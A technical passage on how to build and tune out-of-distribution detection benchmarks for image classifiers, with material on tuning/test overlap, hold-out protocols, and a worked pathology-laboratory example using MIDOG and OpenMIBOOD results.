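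The pool of five datasets gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ordered triples of ID, tuning and test datasets. Running them all takes only five ID models and 20 rounds of tuning, because each tuned detector can be tested on three datasets. CIFAR-100 and CelebA both show people, and 18 of the triples contain both. In six of those 18, one is the tuning dataset and the other is the test dataset, so people would appear in both the tuning and the test data. Leaving out all 18 gives 42 triples.

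### Separate classes from the same source

Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, for tuning detectors on the OOD data used in the test. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore has separate tuning images. The two CIFAR suites use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that the test leaves out, and the two ImageNet suites use 1,763 images removed from OpenImage-O. The software tries a detector's possible settings on the tuning images, then runs the final test with the setting that gave the best AUROC on them.

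OOD images used to train a classifier must also share no classes with the test data. For the CIFAR suites, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that Tiny ImageNet does not use and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. The first version of OpenOOD allowed training and test classes to overlap, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They offer no such training set for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect one without overlap.

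These rules separate the images and the classes, but not the sources. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O each supply both tuning and test images in the same suite. A shared source can improve results. For example, with CIFAR-100 as ID, Outlier Exposure trained on the remaining 597 ImageNet classes reached an AUROC of 88.30% on near-OOD and 81.41% on far-OOD data, about 8 and 4 points above the softmax baseline.

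Zhang and colleagues attribute the large near-OOD gain to the similarity between the training images and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD datasets. On far-OOD data, Outlier Exposure did worse than KNN, which reached 82.40% without any OOD images.

### Leaving out the whole dataset

Lee and Kang measured how much a detector gains from having seen the dataset it will face in the test. They split the ID test images into halves A and B, and split every OOD dataset in half as well. They then fitted and tested each detector under two protocols:

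- **Within:** fit on half A and one half of the test OOD dataset, then test on half B and the other half of that dataset.
- **Hold-out:** fit on half A and one half of every other OOD dataset, then test on the same images as before.

Only the OOD images used for fitting differ, so the gap between the two AUROCs measures the benefit of having seen the test dataset. The experiments applied both protocols to 11 public ImageNet-1K classifiers and to six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times. The OOD datasets were the five from OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K suite and, with small changes, the six from its CIFAR-100 suite.

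Most of the detectors start from d_c, the squared distance between an image's features and the average features of class c. The calculation first rescales the features so that directions with a large natural spread count less. To have a baseline that uses no OOD data, Lee and Kang defined a score called VarRatio:

S = log(smallest d_c) − log(variance of d_c across the classes).

An image gets a high score if it is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. A second detector, with one constant α, uses the smallest distance minus α times the variance. Larger fits combine 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance and the gap between the two largest outputs, or use all the features directly. The table gives mean AUROCs.

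| What the detector fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 numbers, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 numbers, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
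| All features, neural network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points when the test dataset wasn't used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so the detector fitted on five OOD datasets did worse on the sixth than VarRatio, a formula that used none.

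The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. The FPR95 of the linear fit rose from 4.98% to 35.32% on ImageNet and from 26.20% to 79.84% on CIFAR-100. Someone relying on the within result for ImageNet would expect the detector to miss one OOD image in 20, but it would miss about one in three from a new dataset.

The within protocol with a linear fit on all features closely resembles the separability probe of Long and colleagues. The probe's high scores are therefore a poor target for detectors that must work on unfamiliar datasets.

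### Tuning a single constant

Researchers usually choose a constant on the one dataset that the benchmark designates for tuning, then test on that dataset and all the others. Lee and Kang tested this practice with OpenImage-O as the tuning dataset for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100. The AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100. When they left out each test dataset in turn and chose the constant on the rest, they got 89.41% and 80.73%. Tuning on the designated dataset therefore hardly overstated the AUROC.

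This supports OpenOOD's tuning split for a detector with one constant, but less strongly for ODIN, which has two. The designated dataset is also one of the test datasets. Tuning also achieved little, as the tuned detector scored 0.27 points higher than VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.10 lower on CIFAR-100.

A formula without constants can still benefit from test data if its inventors chose it after seeing results on the usual datasets. Lee and Kang checked part of this risk by varying VarRatio's exponent and an added constant, and choosing the best values on the ImageNet test data. The median gain over the original formula was only 0.19 points, so these two choices can't explain much of VarRatio's performance.

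### Class identity

More parameters alone do not widen the gap. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers and increased the parameters from 13 to about 540,000. On ImageNet, the within AUROC rose from 92.09% to 93.36%, while the hold-out AUROC changed little, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

The kind of information used in the fit mattered more. An ImageNet classifier gives 1,000 distances per image, one for each class. If they stay in class order, a linear fit can learn a rule such as "flag images close to the honeycomb class", which may suit textures but not faces. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest hides which class each one belongs to, without changing their values or the size of the fit.

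| Distances | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05% | 88.94% | 86.85% | 80.02% |
| In class order | 98.44% | 90.11% | 92.95% | 76.12% |

The gap was larger with class order on all 17 networks. Class order still gave the better average hold-out result on ImageNet, but it was harmful on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet result is not very stable, since sorted distances did better when Lee and Kang used a fixed setting for the linear fit.

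### Where the evidence is limited

Lee and Kang tested only linear fits and one type of neural network, on two benchmarks. They could not retrain the public ImageNet classifiers, so only the CIFAR-100 results show how much the gap varies between training runs.

The hold-out protocol also leaves some sources in both the tuning and test data. More than half of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist, so when NINCO is the test dataset, the tuning data still includes other iNaturalist photographs. The true gap for a new source could therefore be larger.

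The name "dataset identity" may also suggest more than the gap can show. The gap measures how much of the gain fails to transfer, but it can't separate the effect of content found in only one dataset from the effect of differences in camera, resizing or compression. For example, a detector that has learned to flag digits will still fail on faces, even though it has learned something about content.

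### A length and an angle

For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derived the gap from the average position of each dataset in feature space. The derivation assumes that ID and OOD images spread around their averages in the same way:

1. Rescale the features so that the images of every dataset have variance 1 in every direction, and place the ID average at zero.
2. Let Δ be the arrow from the ID average to the average of the test OOD dataset, and ‖Δ‖ its length.
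3. A linear detector scores an image by how far it lies along some direction u, where u has length 1. ID scores then average 0 and OOD scores average u · Δ, so the two groups are u · Δ standard deviations apart.
4. If the detector was fitted on the test dataset, the best direction points along Δ, and the separation is ‖Δ‖.
5. If it was fitted on other OOD datasets, u points along their average shift from the ID data. With an angle θ between this direction and Δ, the separation is ‖Δ‖ cos θ.
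6. The difference between the two separations is ‖Δ‖ − ‖Δ‖ cos θ = ‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

For example, suppose the features have two dimensions, with the ID average at (0, 0), the tuning dataset's average at (2, 0) and the test dataset's average at (0.8, 1.83). Both datasets' averages are 2 units from the ID average, and cos θ is 0.4. A detector fitted on the tuning dataset uses only the first coordinate, where the test average is just 0.8 units from the ID average. It doesn't use the second coordinate, which contains most of the test dataset's shift.

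If the scores are normally distributed, a separation of s corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 arises because AUROC compares two random scores, whose difference has variance 2. With ‖Δ‖ = 2, the results are:

| Tuning data | cos θ | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 1 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Other datasets with a similar shift | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
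| Other datasets with a different shift | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Other datasets with an unrelated shift | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cosines of 0.9 and 0.4 are realistic. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.910 for inputs that omit class identity, such as sorted distances, and 0.418 for inputs that include it. Two OOD datasets may lie near different classes, but their distances can look much the same once sorted, so their shifts point in similar directions.

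They converted AUROCs back to separations and compared the formula's predictions with the measured gaps in 274 combinations of network and input. The rank correlation was 0.973. The formula predicted the size of the gap less accurately, with the average measured gap ranging from three quarters to five thirds of the prediction.

The formula lets a builder estimate the gap without running the hold-out test. But calculating Δ requires images from the test dataset, so the formula can't predict how a detector will do on a source before anyone has collected images from it.

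### What each grouping leaves for tuning

A benchmark can apply the hold-out protocol by leaving out one OOD dataset for testing and tuning on the others. Each choice of test dataset is called a fold. With five datasets, the grouping determines how many remain for tuning:

| Split | OOD datasets | Tuning datasets in each fold | Test datasets in each fold | Folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-four | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
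| Two-versus-three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Three-versus-two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-versus-one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The folds of a split can share one ID classifier if the OOD images are used only to tune a post-hoc detector. If they are also used to train the classifier, as in Outlier Exposure, each fold needs its own training run.

Lee and Kang also varied the number of tuning datasets while keeping the ID dataset fixed. The table gives the hold-out AUROC for linear fits on the class distances, averaged over every choice of tuning datasets.

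| Tuning datasets | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, class order | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.27% | 84.80% | 76.40% | 67.02% |
| 2 | 88.72% | 87.90% | 78.37% | 70.56% |
| 3 | 88.85% | 89.34% | 79.27% | 72.93% |

The number of tuning datasets can change which detector scores higher. On ImageNet, sorted distances lead by 3.5 points with one tuning dataset, but class order is slightly ahead with three. A three-versus-two split could therefore rank two fitted detectors differently from a one-versus-four split only because the amount of tuning data differs. Only one of the twelve results beats VarRatio, which needs no OOD data and reached 89.13% and 80.84%.

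These results all come from experiments with a single ID dataset, so they don't show how tuning works when three datasets are ID together. They suggest, though, that a three-versus-two split suits detectors with at most one constant better than detectors that fit many features.

For example, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA could be ID, with CIFAR-100 and DTD as OOD. One fold uses DTD for tuning and CIFAR-100 for testing, and the other swaps them. A constant chosen to flag DTD's textures may work poorly on CIFAR-100's objects, such as apples and tractors, so the two folds can give very different results. Each fold also produces a differently tuned detector, so the average result describes the tuning procedure rather than any single detector.

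In a four-versus-one split, any tuning on OOD data would use the test dataset. The builder must therefore choose detectors that need no such tuning, fix the detectors' constants in advance, or find a sixth dataset.

Separate datasets can also share a source. In a one-versus-four split with SVHN as ID, holding out only CIFAR-100 for testing leaves CIFAR-10 in the tuning data, although both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. A stricter fold holds out both CIFAR datasets and tunes on CelebA and DTD. This leaves one fewer dataset for tuning, but the test images come from a source not used in tuning.

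### The same rule in domain generalisation

Leave-one-domain-out tests in OOD generalisation follow a similar plan. For example, a researcher might train a classifier on photographs, paintings and clipart and test it on sketches of the same classes.

Tuning is probably harder to transfer in OOD detection than in classification. A classifier can learn what sketches and photographs of dogs have in common, but house numbers, textures and faces may share nothing except that they are not ID, so a rule learned from two of them might not apply to the third.

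In both fields, researchers may not use the left-out dataset to choose settings. Lee and Kang take this rule from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which formulated it for domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call any choice based on the test domain "oracle selection" and ask researchers to disclose it. The rule also applies to choosing among trained models, so researchers break it if they train ten versions of a detector and report the one with the best test AUROC.

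Oracle selection can be useful when a researcher discloses it and applies it to the competing methods. Lee and Kang chose the constants of four rival detectors on the test data, which gave those detectors an unfair advantage. VarRatio still beat the best of the four, averaging 89.08% against 86.01% on ImageNet and 80.74% against 79.37% on CIFAR-100. Its lead is more convincing because it can't be due to poor tuning of the rivals.

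### Tuning on held-out ID classes

A builder could avoid the problem by tuning without any OOD dataset, for example by removing some classes from the ID training data and treating them as OOD. The detector then can't succeed by recognising another dataset, just as in a test on held-out classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) used an early version of this idea. It divided the ID classes at random into five equal groups and trained five classifiers. Each classifier treated a different group as OOD and learned to distinguish the classes in the other four. For CIFAR-100, each classifier had 80 ID classes and 20 stand-in OOD classes.

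Besides the usual classification loss, each classifier had a penalty based on entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over many classes. With margin m, the penalty is proportional to

max(m + average ID entropy − average OOD entropy, 0).

Vyas and colleagues set m to 0.4. If the average entropy is 0.3 for ID images and 0.5 for the stand-in OOD images, the penalty is proportional to 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and it disappears once the OOD entropy reaches 0.7. They found that raising the OOD entropy without such a limit led to overfitting.

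At test time, the detector combines the confidence of all five classifiers. For any ID image, four of the five have learned its class, so most should be confident. All five should be less certain about a truly OOD image, whose class none of them has learned. Vyas and colleagues report better detection than ODIN on the benchmarks from the ODIN paper, but their method requires training five networks.

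But their procedure still used an outside OOD dataset. They searched for settings on iSUN, a collection of scenes, and after each pass through the training data they also used OOD images to decide which version of the network to keep. They then tested on cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

iSUN was a poor choice for keeping tuning and test data apart. LSUN also consists of scenes, and all the iSUN images had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, like the resized test images. Ahmed and Courville later separated iSUN and the resized versions of both test datasets from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly by pixel colours alone. The results therefore can't show how well the method would work if it used only held-out ID classes.

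In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues propose a tuning method that retrains the classifier on subsets of its own classes. Lee and Kang tried using it to choose the constant α for their own detector on CIFAR-100. The tuned detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen α varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes were in the subsets.

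The variation may come partly from the retrained classifiers. The best α depends on the scale of the distances, and Lee and Kang found that this scale changes greatly with training. For two ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers trained with different recipes, the best values were 0.0761 and 0.0073. So a value that suits a classifier trained on some of the classes may not suit the one trained on all of them.

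The held-out classes may also be the wrong kind of OOD data for tuning, because they resemble near-OOD data. A constant that works well on them could work poorly on noise, textures or images from another camera.

A single negative trial, with one constant and one ID dataset, is not enough to reject the approach. Lee and Kang leave open whether another substitute built from ID data could work. Until someone shows that one does, a builder who tunes on held-out ID classes should repeat the tuning with several class splits and check that the chosen constant stays about the same.

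## Choosing a grouping for a stated use

The right grouping depends on what someone wants to learn from the benchmark. A hospital that will run one classifier on one kind of scan needs a different test from a researcher who claims that a new detector works on any images. A builder can get from the use to the benchmark in seven steps:

1. State what the system must accept and what it must flag.
2. Choose the ID data to match that statement.
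3. List the kinds of OOD input the system is likely to receive.
4. Choose the grouping.
5. Set aside OOD data for tuning.
6. Check for ID content among the OOD images, and for OOD content in the network's pretraining data.
7. Fix the metrics and averages before running any detector.

### Four uses and their groupings

| Use | Suitable grouping | What it cannot show | Cheapest useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
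| A deployed classifier with one known task | The system's own data as the only ID dataset, with OOD data for each expected kind of input | Whether the detector suits any other task | One ID class held out, which takes one more training run |
| A claim that a detector works in general | Each dataset in turn as ID, from several fields | How well the detector will do on a particular new task | One more ID dataset from a different field, with a ready classifier |
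| A system that serves several image sources | All the sources together as ID | How much each source adds to the missed OOD images | The rejection rate for each source, calculated from existing scores |
| A system that must notice new classes from the same camera | Held-out classes, in several draws | How the detector handles other cameras, faults or unrelated images | One OOD dataset from elsewhere, which takes no training |

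The evidence is strongest for the general claim, because the audit of 17 ID datasets showed how often the best detector changes with the ID data. It is weakest for the case with several image sources. OODDB comes closest to that case, but its sources share all their classes.

A deployed classifier needs the held-out class, as an example from farming shows. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of apple leaves, with four diseases and healthy leaves as the five ID classes. Flowers were the near-OOD data, and cars and textures were the far-OOD data. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.415 on flowers, worse than chance. Adding a sixth output for "OOD", trained on 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, raised this to 0.999.

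But flowers, cars and textures look very different from photographs of apple leaves, so the high score is weak evidence that the detector would flag a leaf with an unfamiliar disease. Holding out rust, one of the four diseases, would test this with 1,860 images already in the dataset.

### Steps 1 and 2: what a pathology laboratory accepts

Suppose a pathology laboratory has a classifier that helps count dividing cells in tumours. The classifier labels each 50-by-50-pixel crop as a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. The laboratory has checked it on one type of tumour, with one scanner and one stain. The laboratory wants to accept crops of that kind and flag other types of tumour, other stains and anything that isn't tumour tissue.

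*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) includes data for such a test. It builds three medical benchmarks from 14 datasets, and one of them uses this classification task. That benchmark's images come from MIDOG, a collection of 503 tissue images that covers seven types of tumour from humans and dogs. MIDOG is divided into ten domains, which differ in tumour, scanner or both.

Domain 1a, the ID data, has 50 images, which give 2,328 crops. Gutbrod and colleagues used 40 of the images for training, five for validation and five for testing, so crops from the same image never appear in both the training and the test data. But this leaves a small test set of 251 crops, and a threshold that rejects 5% of them rejects only about 13. A laboratory with more slides of its own should add them.

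Domains 1b and 1c show the same tumour but come from other scanners. In a full-spectrum test, as in OpenOOD v1.5, they would count as ID. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to keep them separate and measure how well a detector distinguishes them from the ID data. They argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to generalise to new equipment, so detecting the change can be more useful.

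MIDOG includes cell labels for both domains, so the laboratory can decide how to group crops from the new scanner by measuring the classifier's accuracy in each domain. If accuracy stays about as high on the new crops, they belong on the ID side. Until that is shown, it is best to keep them as a separate group.

### Step 3: the kinds of OOD input

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides OOD input in medicine into three use-cases, by what went wrong before the image reached the classifier. The last column applies these use-cases to the laboratory.

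| Use-case | Example for a frontal chest X-ray classifier | Example for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated input | An X-ray of a hand, or an ordinary photograph | Cervical cells with another stain |
| Incorrectly prepared input | A side view, or a blurry image | A crop from another scanner |
| Input missing from the training data through selection bias | A disease the classifier never learned | Another type of tumour |

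Cao and colleagues tested detectors on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and tissue slides. Their X-ray classifiers learned 10 of 14 findings. The other four, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, served as unseen diseases.

Many detectors performed adequately on unrelated and incorrectly prepared images in the X-ray and retina tests. But on unseen diseases in chest X-rays, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials. A benchmark therefore needs a separate result for each use case that matters to its users.

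Cao and colleagues had no data on unseen diseases for tissue slides. The other tumours in MIDOG fill this gap for the laboratory.

### Step 4: the grouping

The laboratory has one known task, so it needs one fixed ID dataset. Cao and colleagues also tested each ID dataset separately, because a medical system rarely has to handle two types of image at once. Gutbrod and colleagues did the same for their three tasks:

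| ID data | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG domain 1a: cells from one tumour type | Domains 1b and 1c: other scanners | Domains 2 to 7: other tumours | CCAgT (cervical cells) and FNAC 2019 (breast cells), both with other stains |
| PhaKIR: instruments in gallbladder surgery | Frames with medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments, from three datasets | Bowel polyps and eye surgery |
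| OASIS-3: brain MRI scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease | Another MRI setting and another scanner | Strokes, brain tumours and CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and the abdomen |

The CT scans show people from the same study as the MRI scans, with the same two diagnoses, so by their labels they would be covariate-shifted ID. But brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, and a classifier trained on MRI may well give wrong answers. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore count data as near-OOD when they differ enough from the training data to make the classifier unreliable. This rule is a good one for a deployed system because it follows from the task.

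Domains 5 and 7 matter most to the laboratory. They contain other tumours but share the ID data's scanner, institute and stain, so a detector can't identify them from differences in equipment. The other near-OOD domains differ from the ID data in both tumour and equipment. The table gives AUROCs from Gutbrod and colleagues, averaged separately for these two groups.

| Detector | Same tumour, other scanner | Other tumour, other equipment | Other tumour, same equipment | Far-OOD |
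|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 99.2% | 99.5% | 72.6% | 100.0% |
| Residual | 60.3% | 68.2% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| ViM | 59.7% | 65.2% | 56.3% | 84.8% |
| Softmax baseline | 53.4% | 55.5% | 56.9% | 80.9% |

MDSEns is a Mahalanobis detector that measures distances at many network layers and learns a weight for each. Residual measures how much of an image's features lies in directions where ID images hardly vary. ViM combines Residual with the energy score.

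MDSEns separates images almost perfectly when the equipment changes, even if the tumour is the same. When only the tumour changes, its AUROC drops by 27 points. It therefore seems to detect mainly the equipment, as Gutbrod and colleagues also conclude. If the benchmark had left out domains 5 and 7, MDSEns would have looked like an excellent detector of new tumours. MDSEns would be a poor choice for a laboratory that decides to accept the second scanner, because it would flag most crops from that scanner.

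### Step 5: the tuning data

Gutbrod and colleagues tuned detectors on pooled validation images from all of a benchmark's near-OOD datasets, then tested them on other images from the same datasets. Lee and Kang's hold-out experiments showed that this overlap in sources can inflate the results of a detector that fits many parameters.

MDSEns is the detector most exposed to this problem, because it learns its layer weights from OOD images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted such weights with one OOD dataset at a time. The fitted weights were higher for shallow layers on some shifts in MIDOG, for middle layers on some in PhaKIR, and for deeper layers on ImageNet-1K. The weights differed even between SSB-hard and NINCO, which are both near-OOD for ImageNet-1K.

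Cao and colleagues used separate datasets for tuning and testing. For unseen diseases, they tuned on one of the four held-out findings and tested on the other three. For unrelated images, they drew three datasets for tuning. A linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD features had the best average accuracy, which they attribute partly to the variety of the tuning data.

The laboratory could tune on domain 5 and test on domain 7, then swap them. Both have the same equipment as the ID data, so tuning can't succeed by learning to recognise a scanner. The remaining domains would be used only for testing.

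### Step 6: overlap

In MIDOG, all three ID classes also occur in the near-OOD domains, because the other tumours contain dividing cells and lookalikes too. Comparing dataset names would miss this overlap. Under the label rule that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet-1K, these domains would be covariate-shifted ID. Gutbrod and colleagues instead treat tumour type as part of the content, so they class the domains as near-OOD.

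That choice suits the laboratory, which hasn't checked its classifier on other tumours. But accepting a crop from domain 5 does harm only if the classifier mislabels the cell. Gutbrod and colleagues report that the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 81.88% on the ID test set. Calculating the same score for domains 5 and 7 would show whether the classifier tends to mislabel the crops that a detector fails to flag, or handles them well even though the tissue is unfamiliar.

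The classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which consists of ordinary photographs, so the pretraining data probably didn't include the new tumours. A network pretrained on public tissue slides would need a closer check for overlap, because MIDOG is public and its images could be among those slides.

### Step 7: the summary

MDSEns has a mean near-OOD AUROC of 91.84% on MIDOG because five of the seven near-OOD domains involve other equipment. The laboratory should decide before the test to report domains 5 and 7 separately. If most of its unexpected samples will be other tumours from its own scanner, the average for those two domains should be the main result. Deciding after the test would let someone pick the average that favours a preferred detector.

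The laboratory also has to specify which definition of FPR95 it uses. Gutbrod and colleagues describe a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID data, but their values for single MIDOG domains are multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 ID test crops. The values therefore seem to measure false alarms on ID crops rather than missed OOD crops. The laboratory needs both error rates, since false alarms take up staff time and missed tumours can lead to a wrong count.

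Finally, the laboratory should decide how many times to train the classifier. Gutbrod and colleagues list a single random seed for each of their classifiers, so their results can't show how much a detector's score varies between training runs.

### Whether rankings carry over to other fields

The best detector on an ImageNet leaderboard may not be the best one for a laboratory's own images. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors that had earlier results on natural images and found a different ranking on three medical benchmarks. Averaged over the three, the near-OOD AUROC was 80.7% for ViM and 79.8% for Residual, but only 59.7% for SCALE and 57.6% for ASH, which can both be among the best detectors on ImageNet-1K. The softmax baseline scored 53.2%.

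Cao and colleagues had seen something similar five years earlier. The ranking of methods in their medical-image tests was almost the opposite of that in the natural-image tests by Shafaei and colleagues, although both groups used the same code for the methods they shared.

A medical classifier can be more confident on OOD images than on ID ones. In the surgery benchmark, when the classifier labelled ID images "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79%. For robotic instruments from another dataset, the average was 94%. A detector that relies on confidence then ranks many OOD images as more likely to be in-distribution than ID ones.

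Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors suit medical images, while detectors based on the classifier's outputs suit natural images. They suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features more compact.

The study by Krumpl and colleagues, from September 2026, casts doubt on the second half of that conclusion. It compares 23 detectors on natural, medical and industrial images, including a new one of their own called PRISM. PRISM uses no OOD images and works as follows:

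1. Take the network's activations at several depths, average each set over the image and scale it to length 1.
2. Join the results into one long vector.
3. Find the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most among ID training images.
4. Measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average within those directions.
5. Measure the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside them.
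6. Multiply the two numbers to get the OOD score.

The table gives mean AUROCs for six of the 23 detectors. MDS++ is another variant of the Mahalanobis detector.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Medical (OpenMIBOOD) | Industrial (ICONIC-444) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 89.96% | 94.86% | 96.56% |
| MDS++ | 89.88% | 84.09% | 96.12% |
| GRAM | 85.61% | 75.12% | 97.55% |
| MDSEns | 54.41% | 98.41% | 93.81% |
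| Softmax baseline | 77.94% | 57.82% | 73.06% |
| SCALE | 69.02% | 66.52% | 75.54% |

MDSEns is the best of the 23 detectors on medical images but close to chance on ImageNet-1K. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, though, feature-based detectors also lead on ImageNet-1K, and SCALE does worse than the softmax baseline. The likely reason is their classifier, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. Their earlier study of 56 classifiers had found that SCALE depends heavily on the original recipe. On Textures, SCALE reached 71.05%, compared with 97.5% in Long and colleagues' tests. Builders should therefore test detectors on the exact classifier their system will use.

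PRISM has the best mean over all three fields, 93.92% against 89.13% for MDS++. But a third of each task's weight in that mean is for unrelated images, such as handwritten digits when ImageNet-1K is ID, and PRISM does very well on those. On closer OOD data, it can lose to much simpler detectors. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was 70.59%, against 78.49% for the softmax baseline. On the near-OOD domains of MIDOG, it reached 76.23%.

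Krumpl and colleagues also rank the detectors on 140 OOD test sets. PRISM has the best average rank, 3.0, followed by GRAM with 6.3. The 140 tests are not independent, because they come from 20 classifiers (by a count of the tasks and networks in the study) and 72 of them belong to ICONIC-444. Because the study is broad, it still supports a general claim better than any single ID dataset could, but other researchers have yet to confirm the result for PRISM.

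### When the network has already seen the OOD images

The MIDOG classifier started from ImageNet-1K weights, and Krumpl and colleagues used ImageNet photographs as part of its OOD data. These photographs are OOD despite the pretraining, because the classifier's only labels are "dividing cell", "lookalike" and "neither". If "OOD" meant "unlike anything in the network's training data", the photographs would count as ID, and accepting them would be correct.

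Hardly any public OOD dataset would be new to a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images that probably include apples, faces and house numbers. CLIP's training data can't define the ID group either, because the same network can classify images using any list of class names. The definition therefore has to come from the task, with an image counted as OOD if the system should not give an answer for it.

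A serious objection to this is that people run OOD tests to find out how a detector handles unfamiliar objects. If pretraining included apples, the network's features may already separate them from CIFAR-10's cats and trucks, and the test measures recognition of a known object. The result could then be too optimistic for an object that appeared only after pretraining. Comparing CLIP with a network trained only on the ID data would also be unfair, because CLIP's training included the OOD classes. Consistent with this worry, Galil and colleagues found better results for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of their OOD classes.

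However, earlier training on a type of image doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognize it as out-of-distribution. The softmax baseline on the MIDOG classifier had an AUROC of 55.87% on the group of unrelated images that included ImageNet photographs. Training on cells may have erased much of what the network had learned about the photographs, or the softmax score may not reflect that knowledge.

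The objection limits what a good result can support, but it doesn't change which images are OOD. If users will mostly send everyday objects by mistake, broad pretraining is a real advantage of the system, and a test that includes it is fair. If the system has to notice a product that didn't exist during pretraining, or a very rare tumour, success on apples is weak evidence. A builder can let readers judge this by reporting:

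- The network's pretraining data and the date when their collection ended.
- Whether each OOD class occurs in those data, and whether it had a label there. If the data are not public, the honest entry is "unknown".
- Separate results for OOD classes that occur in the pretraining data and classes that don't.
- The same detector on a network trained only on the ID data, where there are enough images. ICONIC-444 is large enough for this, but the 40 training images in MIDOG's domain 1a probably are not.
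- Results on OOD images that the network cannot have seen, because someone took them after the cut-off date or never published them.

The laboratory is well placed to provide the last of these. If its archive holds slides of other tumours that it never put online, it could use them as OOD images. No public network would have been trained on them, and they come from the same scanner as the ID data.
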